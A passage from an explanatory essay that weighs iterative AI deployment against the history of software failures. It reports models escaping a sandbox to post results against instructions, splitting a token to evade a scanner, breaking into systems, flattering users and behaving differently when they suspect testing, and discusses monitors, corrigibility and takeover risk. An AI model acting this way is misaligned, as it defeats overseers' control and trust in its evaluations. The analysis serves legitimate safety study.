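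Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI added the view that AI improves steadily, which makes the current system the best source of lessons about the next one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", though it says lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. If AI instead jumped suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers could only practise for that moment, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI says it may limit a model to trusted users or a constrained environment if the model's risks ever outweigh its benefits.

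OpenAI cited GPT-2, a text generator it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of its old, more cautious approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which looks much like iterative deployment. Brundage also objected that the company's new post favoured releasing a model unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger. The software record supports this objection. AECL kept the Therac-25 in use, and the US aviation regulator let the 737 MAX keep flying, while the evidence against each was still incomplete.

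OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them to GitHub. No test before deployment had caught such behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work, then restored limited access. The company considers this a success for iterative deployment. This version was more cautious than the one OpenAI described in 2023, because the first users were its own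 employees.

For the policy to make AI safe, five things have to be true:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. The damage is small enough to survive.
3. The developer can find the cause.
4. The repair covers the whole failure class.
5. The repair arrives, and spreads, before the next serious failure.

### Whether anyone notices

Intrusions are easier to miss than outages. The criminals behind the MOVEit thefts seem to have been testing the flaw they used for two years before anyone else knew about it. AI failures have also varied in how quickly they were found. ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days, while Anthropic took seven months to find an attack that one of its models had carried out in January.

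John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that AI developers' methods will make failures harder to see. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers are no better off. Wentworth argues that training a model on people's ratings similarly removes the faults that raters can see and favours those they overlook, so a company may train until it sees no more problems even though some remain.

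The flattering version of ChatGPT is good evidence for part of this argument, because users' ratings had rewarded the flattery. But the same users noticed it almost at once when they read each other's conversations. Wentworth's mechanism is more worrying for faults that nobody would recognise in a transcript, such as slightly biased advice on a subject the user doesn't know.

Sometimes people watch a system closely and still don't know what to look for. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and harmed people's brains over decades. He also imagines somebody who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and shares the plans without asking whether the design could become a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not reveal that danger. Log4j was a milder case in software, because its dangerous feature worked for eight years as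 its developers intended.

Developers may also be measuring the wrong thing. Wentworth quotes another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. A developer can improve a model's persuasion by trial and error, because votes are easy to count. There is no comparable count of how well the model helps Bob decide, so a company that releases a model, measures the results and adjusts it may only make the model more persuasive.

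### Whether the damage is survivable

The history of software provides very little evidence about failures that make further learning impossible, because no software failure has come close to doing that. Software failures killed patients and passengers, but the industries responsible carried on and could change their designs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI will be different from earlier software. Their 2025 book argues that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). If that killed everyone, nobody could use the failure to make later systems safer.

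Yudkowsky develops the point with cases from engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update mistakenly overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so NASA could no longer send updates to correct this or any other error. *Irretrievability* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. NASA understood the physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

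Software failures have also disabled the tools needed to fix them. Cloudflare's 2019 outage locked its engineers out of their own control panel, and many of the computers that CrowdStrike crashed could no longer download a fix. Both companies recovered because people could still reach the machines another way. Yudkowsky worries that a sufficiently capable AI could block every way of correcting it.

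He doesn't deny that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he objects that any experiment we can survive uses an AI that cannot kill us, and that an AI that reasons well will know this. Similarly, seeing how a man handles ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust him with a billion, because the man can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He accepts that each new level of capability brings some chance of a catastrophe people cannot recover from. But he expects work on weaker AIs to reduce that chance substantially, because researchers can study how those AIs misbehave, use them to do safety research, and strengthen the world's defences before the next level. He and another commenter think the dispute is about how much of this preparation carries over to more capable AIs, which Yudkowsky's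 essay doesn't settle.

A simple calculation shows why it matters how much developers learn from deployment. Suppose the first of eight successive models carries a 1% risk of irreversible catastrophe, and each new model would be twice as dangerous as the last if developers learned nothing. Suppose also that what they learn from each model removes some share of the risk from the next.

| Share of the risk removed by each round of learning | Risk from the eighth model | Risk over all eight |
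|---|---|---|
| 75% | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% | 8% |
| 25% | 17% | 41% |

The inputs are invented, and nobody knows what share of the risk learning removes. But two people who agree that learning works could still reach opposite conclusions about whether to build the eighth model, only because one thinks it removes a quarter of the risk and the other thinks it removes three-quarters.

Defenders of iterative deployment also argue that small failures give warning of large ones, and in older technology they usually did. Attackers had used the same flaw against TalkTalk twice before the big theft, and foam had struck the space shuttle Atlantis before a foam strike destroyed Columbia. In both cases, people did too little about the warning. Anthropic had likewise described milder forms of its models' recklessness before the models attacked real systems. Gradual release can therefore produce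 warnings, but it doesn't make a company act on them.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. In this case the information was harmless and even useful.

### Finding the cause and covering the class

Programmers can usually find the cause of a failure if they can reproduce it. AI developers can reproduce failures more easily than AECL could. Anthropic, for example, reran its models' attacks and corrected its first explanation.

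Such experiments show what makes a model misbehave more often, but not why. Yudkowsky compares today's developers to alchemists or, more charitably, to the metallurgists of earlier centuries, who recorded which recipes worked without understanding the crystals inside the metal. Those metallurgists did make good steel, and working from recipes is reasonable when a bad batch does little harm. His comparison therefore weakens the argument most if the second premise is also false.

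The fourth premise has the worst record in software, where attackers often use variants of flaws that have already been patched. OpenAI's repair of its long-running model is hard to judge by this standard, because the company tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity, but such a test mainly shows whether the repair covers known failures. At about the time OpenAI restored access, its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, a setting that OpenAI monitored less completely than employees' use.

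### Repair times and the growth of AI's abilities

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Over a repair that takes *t* months, it would grow by a factor of

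2^(t / 3.6)

| Repair | Time taken | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the flattering ChatGPT update | About 3 days | 2% |
| Cloudflare's repair programme after November 2025 | About 5 months | 2.6 times |
| Android's move to memory-safe languages | About 6 years | About a million times |

This is a comparison of rates, not a forecast. The longest tasks that public models can now complete take a person about 27 hours. A task a million times longer would take roughly 14,000 working years, and no measured trend justifies predicting that models will complete one.

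METR's rate may also overstate how fast AI improves at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task length actually doubled every year, it would grow by about a third during a repair like Cloudflare's and 64-fold during one like Android's.

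Even at the slower rate, AI developers face a difficulty that Google's engineers didn't. A buffer overflow in 2025 is the same mistake that the Morris worm exploited in 1988, so a repair that took six years still addressed the right problem when it was finished. AI developers may still be repairing one kind of behaviour when the next model acquires another. OpenAI found that its earlier models gave up when the sandbox stopped them, whereas the new one kept looking for a way out, so a sandbox that had held for years became inadequate even though nobody had changed it.

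AI developers have the advantage of being able to distribute a repair quickly. Log4j's repair spread slowly because every user had to update separately, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for all its customers in a day. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. OpenAI recognises that anyone releasing weights should first consider how a malicious person could modify them.

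### Flaws that adapt to the repair

A buffer overflow left in a program for ten years does not change, although attackers adapt by looking for whatever the last patch missed. An AI system can get round a safeguard by itself. During OpenAI's internal trial, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password that programs use, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them again when its program ran. It wrote openly that it was doing this to avoid the scanner, so OpenAI could be sure of the reason.

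A flaw in an AI model may survive a repair and also stay hidden when the repair is tested, a problem that software patches don't have. When OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, they could run the old attack against the new version and trust the result, because OpenSSL could not distinguish a test from a real visitor. Anthropic cannot be as sure of a repair to its newest model, because the model often suspects that it is being tested and may behave differently when it does.

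Other differences favour AI. A successful change to a model's training can improve its behaviour in many situations at once, whereas a patch to one program fixes only that program. AI may also speed up the elimination of whole classes of bugs in conventional software, as when AI agents converted the program Bun to Rust. OpenAI suggests that AI could also make formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, practical on a large scale. Doing this by hand has been too expensive for most software.

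### Learning without a public release

A cautious developer might try to provoke the failures in a laboratory and avoid the risk of releasing the model. This approach could have prevented some software disasters, such as Heartbleed.

Laboratory results can also mislead. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool came from Epic, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This supports OpenAI's claim that tests cannot replace use. But doctors using the tool would not necessarily have known what it missed. Outside researchers had to compare its predictions with what later happened to the patients to find the missed cases.

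The rarer a fault is, the more widely a company needs to release a model to find it. People need to give the model about 3*N* tasks to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that appears in one task out of *N*. If 3,000 employees each give a model ten tasks a day, then in one day they can be fairly sure of seeing a fault that appears in one task out of 10,000.

| How often the fault appears | Tasks needed | Time with employees only | Cases on the first day with 100 million public tasks |
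|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 day | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,000 days | 10 |

An internal trial finds the common fault within a day and spares the public thousands of failures. Employees would need almost three years to find the rare one, while a public release would reveal it on the first morning but cause about ten failures. Those failures are acceptable if the fault is a rude answer, but not if it is help with making a biological weapon. The calculation assumes that employees use the model as the public would and recognise the fault when they see it.

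When a developer withholds a model from the public, it learns less about misuse, and people have less time to adjust before a rival releases something similar. Defenders also lose a useful tool, since AI has already found many thousands of software flaws. But the developer can still learn something if it uses the model internally, as OpenAI did.

Some researchers hope to use this period to make AI *corrigible*, meaning that it reliably lets people correct it or switch it off. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly obedient AI and work carefully towards a fully corrigible one. It takes the idea seriously but argues that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

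### Preparing for failures nobody prevented

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that making models behave well should be only one part of a wider set of defences. They call resilience the most neglected part today and think it "must become central". Resilience here means that people and institutions can absorb a failure and recover from it. For example, a water company that lets AI control its pumps could keep enough trained staff to run them by hand.

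Resilience depends on fewer of the five premises. The staff at the pumps don't have to know why the AI failed, or whether its developer has repaired the whole class of failure. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked the same way. Resilience also helps against models that no responsible company controls. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so a repair by one developer will not protect people from other developers' models.

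They also argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower than models improve. If they are right, the fifth premise is easier to satisfy, because fewer people will depend on a new system before its developer finds its worst faults. However, organisations are also slow to install fixes, as the history of Log4j shows.

Adoption may not be slow where failures would do the most damage. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI is becoming part of the core operation of America's critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Dependence on AI also weakens resilience, because a company that has used it to run its pumps for ten years without trouble will be tempted to stop paying people who know how to run them themselves.

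Resilience cannot make the second premise true if the failure is as bad as Yudkowsky expects. He would treat strong defences as another part of a plan that people can try only once. Such defences are more useful against failures like those in the software record, which were serious and sometimes fatal but left most of society working.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Limits on access are the closest thing AI has to class elimination, and they could go further than they do today. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day release technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. A drug company could then receive the design of a molecule without connecting the model to its laboratory. Less drastic limits each rule out a narrower class of failure.

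| Limit | Failures it rules out while it holds | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Attacks on outside systems | Harmful advice that a person follows |
| Permission to read records but not change them | Deleted or altered records | Private data in the model's answers |
| A person must approve each payment | Payments that nobody approved | Payments that somebody approved without reading |
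| Customers receive the AI's design and never the AI | Actions by the model on customers' systems | Hidden faults in the design |

Commercial pressure will tempt a company to relax any of these limits. Prompt injection remains common partly because customers want assistants that can read strangers' messages and act on them.

These barriers are themselves software, so the record of conventional flaws applies to them directly. OpenAI's model got out through an ordinary vulnerability in its sandbox. Patching only that vulnerability would have been an instance fix, and the next model might have found another in less than an hour.

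A barrier can be much smaller than the model it contains, which makes a stronger remedy practical, namely proving that the barrier's code is correct. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. If AI greatly reduces that work, developers could eliminate whole classes of flaws from the barriers around their models. They would still have to set those barriers up correctly. The Claude models that attacked outside organisations could reach the internet without breaking a barrier, because somebody had left the connection open by mistake.
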